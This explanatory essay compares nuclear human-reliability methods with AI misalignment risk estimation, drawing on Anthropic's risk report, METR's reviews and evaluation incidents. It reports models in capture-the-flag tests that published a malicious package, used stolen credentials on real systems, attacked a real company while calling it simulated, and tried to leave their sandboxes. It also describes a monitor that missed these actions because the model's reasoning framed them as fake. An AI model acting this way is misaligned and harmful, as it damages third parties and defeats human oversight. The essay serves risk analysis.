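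*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. Importance sampling also needs the exact probability of each input, which no developer knows for real users. The paper instead breaks the rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one random input in 100 reaches the first of four score levels, and one in 100 of the inputs at each level reaches the next, the probability of reaching the fourth is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. A few thousand trials at each level could be enough to estimate it.

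This closely resembles multiplying probabilities along an event tree. But the researchers measure each probability among the inputs that passed the previous level, so they don't have to assume that the steps are independent. Analysts of portable equipment would need the same kind of data to learn how much a late declaration increases the chance of failing to connect the generator. The researchers' method works only once someone has defined the inputs and the bad output, and "the model damages a stranger's computer because it misreads its situation" is much harder to define than a single token.

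### A risk estimate built on judgment

For that kind of harm, developers mostly rely on judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the possibility that the company's Claude models cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intends. The argument has eight main claims, most with a probability expressed in words. For example, the models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere.

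Four arguments support the second of these claims, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the way the current models were trained, and the results of alignment tests. Anthropic rates the misalignment as "unlikely" on the first and last, and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. It would be a mistake to convert these ratings to probabilities and multiply them, because the four arguments address the same question and can be wrong for the same reason. With 0.2 for "unlikely" and 0.35 for "somewhat unlikely", the result would be about 0.005, yet a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could undermine both the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models.

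The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". It also says Anthropic retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. As with the faulty control panels at River Bend, people had counted on a safeguard without knowing that part of it didn't work.

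### METR's review of the estimate

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

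A shut-down reactor poses less risk than a running one, whether or not its crew is competent. Similarly, a model that can't do catastrophic damage is low-risk even if its aims are bad. But a low risk estimate that is correct for one model can be a poor guide to the next, which may be more capable.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, enough capability to succeed, and a failure of the safeguards, and that the safeguards fail with a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that the company will accept a risk of up to 1,000 in a million.

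| Probability that the model is misaligned | Risk if it has a 0.001 chance of being capable enough | Risk if it has a 0.1 chance of being capable enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 in a million | 500 in a million |
| 0.1 | 50 in a million | 5,000 in a million |
| 0.5 | 250 in a million | 25,000 in a million |

People whose estimates of the probability of misalignment differ by a factor of fifty can still agree that the weaker model's risk is acceptable, but for the stronger model the answer depends on whose estimate is right. A developer can do this calculation before it has a good estimate of any of the probabilities, and can use it to identify which probability needs better evidence before the next release.

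Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither. METR received extensive non-public data for a second review, published in November. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from AI systems doing AI research was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. As in the Clinton case, two competent groups could roughly agree on the risk and still disagree about whether it had exceeded a threshold.

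### Simulated tests with real targets

By the time of these reviews, Anthropic had already found cases in which a supposed test was real. It disclosed three on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each case, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a target machine to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. An outside company had built the tests.

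Claude Mythos 5 used a disposable email address to register at PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described all this as part of a simulation. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. The model identified the company as real in its reasoning but treated it as part of the exercise.

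In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September it thought it had trusted that reasoning too much. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anyone counting failures can therefore record the same event as a bad network setting or as bad behaviour by the model. Degonish's records of generator failures raised the same difficulty.

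Nobody can rerun the decision at Fukushima's Unit 3, but researchers can rerun a model's decision. Doing so changed how Anthropic saw another incident, in which an internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real. When the researchers restarted the model at the same point, it backed off only about 5.5 percent of the time. An investigator with only the original transcript would have recorded a success without learning how rarely the model backed off.

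Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. None of them had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. After the incidents, Anthropic built a test that did, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs.

Neither the 82 percent figure from the new test nor the much lower figure from the earlier scan is a failure rate for ordinary use. The new test used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour. The scan, which uncovered the first three incidents, found six runs of this kind in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500, but most of those runs probably never presented the same temptation. Anthropic says it does not know how often the necessary conditions arise in real deployments.

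### Separating the situation from the failure

Nuclear analysts would recognise the 82 percent as something like a human error probability. A risk estimate also needs the frequency of the scenario:

harmful runs = number of runs × frequency of the scenario × probability of failure in it

If one run in 10,000 combined an impossible task, unclear limits and an open connection, a failure probability of 0.82 would give about 82 harmful runs per million. If only one run in 10 million did, there would be about one harmful run in 12 million. With the estimate split this way, the developer can see that the missing number is how often these conditions occur together, and can look for it in usage records instead of running the simulated test another thousand times.

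The scenario also has to be specific, because FLEX experts who imagined different weather gave very different answers. Models' behavior varies just as much between similar-looking tests. The table compares the new capture-the-flag test with one in which a model could finish its task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, capture-the-flag test | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
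|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An analyst who wanted a single multiplier for how much safer Mythos 5.1 is than Mythos 5 would estimate about 0.4 from the first test and zero from the second. Opus 5's behavior varied even more when Anthropic restarted it just before the harmful steps in the original incidents. It avoided those steps every time in the Mythos 5 transcript and almost never in the research model's.

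It is also worth collecting and publishing separate estimates from different people, as the FLEX panel's organisers did. Readers can spot the apparent mistake in the panel's averages only because each expert's answers were published. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence from the incidents meant. A risk report could print each researcher's probability for each claim beside the company's overall rating, so outsiders could see whether "very unlikely" was a consensus or an average of 0.001 and 0.3.

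### Where the comparison with operators fails

The numbers in human reliability methods should not be carried over to AI. THERP's error rates come from people turning switches and reading dials, and SPAR-H's multipliers describe how stress, fatigue and poor training affect people. A language model doesn't get cold hands or forget a procedure it last practised three years ago. But it may conclude that the power plant isn't real, and no human reliability method has a multiplier for that. Starting an AI estimate at 0.01 because SPAR-H does would make the estimate look better supported than it is.

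Copies of one model are also more alike than any two operators. A plant with one badly trained crew still has other crews, but if a model has a weakness in a given situation, every copy in that situation has it, all over the world and on the same day. In the Opus 4.7 incident, all four separate runs attacked the same company.

This makes one model less useful as a check on another. Anthropic tested whether its offline monitoring, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review other models' work, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. At Fukushima, headquarters adopted the operators' mistake about the isolation condenser in much the same way. Claude's comments in the risk report may be useful for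 finding gaps, but they shouldn't count as an independent second opinion.

The system being assessed also keeps changing. A portable generator tested in 2019 is still roughly the same machine in 2022, but Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 before releasing one. The first had some training on tasks where the right response was to accept failure. The second, made without that training, did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now thinks removing the training was a mistake. The tests were too coarse to detect a difference that later seemed important, and it would not have been safe to use data from the first version to assess the second.

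A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk report. People in a drill also know that it is a drill, but the effect on a model is harder to correct for because its direction is unclear. A model might behave better when it thinks someone is grading it, but in the capture-the-flag test the models behaved worse. In every run where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, it treated something as fake in its reasoning. In 76 percent of those runs it was the whole environment, and in the rest it was the people or companies the model was dealing with. This reasoning was partly correct because the test was a simulation, so the result can't establish what the model would do in a real system.

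Running the test 150,000 times instead of 150 would make the 82 percent figure very precise, but it would still be the rate for a simulated internet run by an automated auditor. A developer can and should build many more situations than a nuclear trainer can, but can't include a configuration error that nobody knows about.

### Whether to borrow the nuclear approach

The best reason to borrow the method is that people will make the decisions with or without it. A company that releases a model has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not anyone has written down how. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment, and points out that companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders could clearly verify or falsify. A risk model with stated scenarios and separate estimates would at least give reviewers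 specific claims to challenge. AI developers can also replace guesses with data more easily than the FLEX panel could, since they can rerun a decision hundreds of times and check forecasts of rare outputs against real usage.

Cotra also makes much of the case against such estimates. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent, with no settled way to measure whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. Nuclear analysts had a well-understood machine, decades of control-room data and operators who wanted the plant to survive, yet the central estimates of the six experts on the NRC's FLEX panel still ranged from 0.01 to 0.8 for a single decision. A first attempt for AI seems unlikely to do better. A figure such as 0.3 percent could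 also easily end up in a regulation or press release without its caveats.

That objection is convincing for a single probability of catastrophe, but much less so for its parts. Developers can measure how often a monitor misses a known kind of attack, or how often a particular version of a model leaves its sandbox in a particular test, so they should put numbers on both. No evidence yet justifies choosing 0.01 over 0.1 for the chance that a future model has hidden aims, so a developer should try both values and see whether its decision changes.

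Developers should be most careful about using a low estimate to remove a protection, as should nuclear plants that seek credit for FLEX. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That barrier would have worked whether the model's failure probability was 0.01 or 0.82. It would not have prevented a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.
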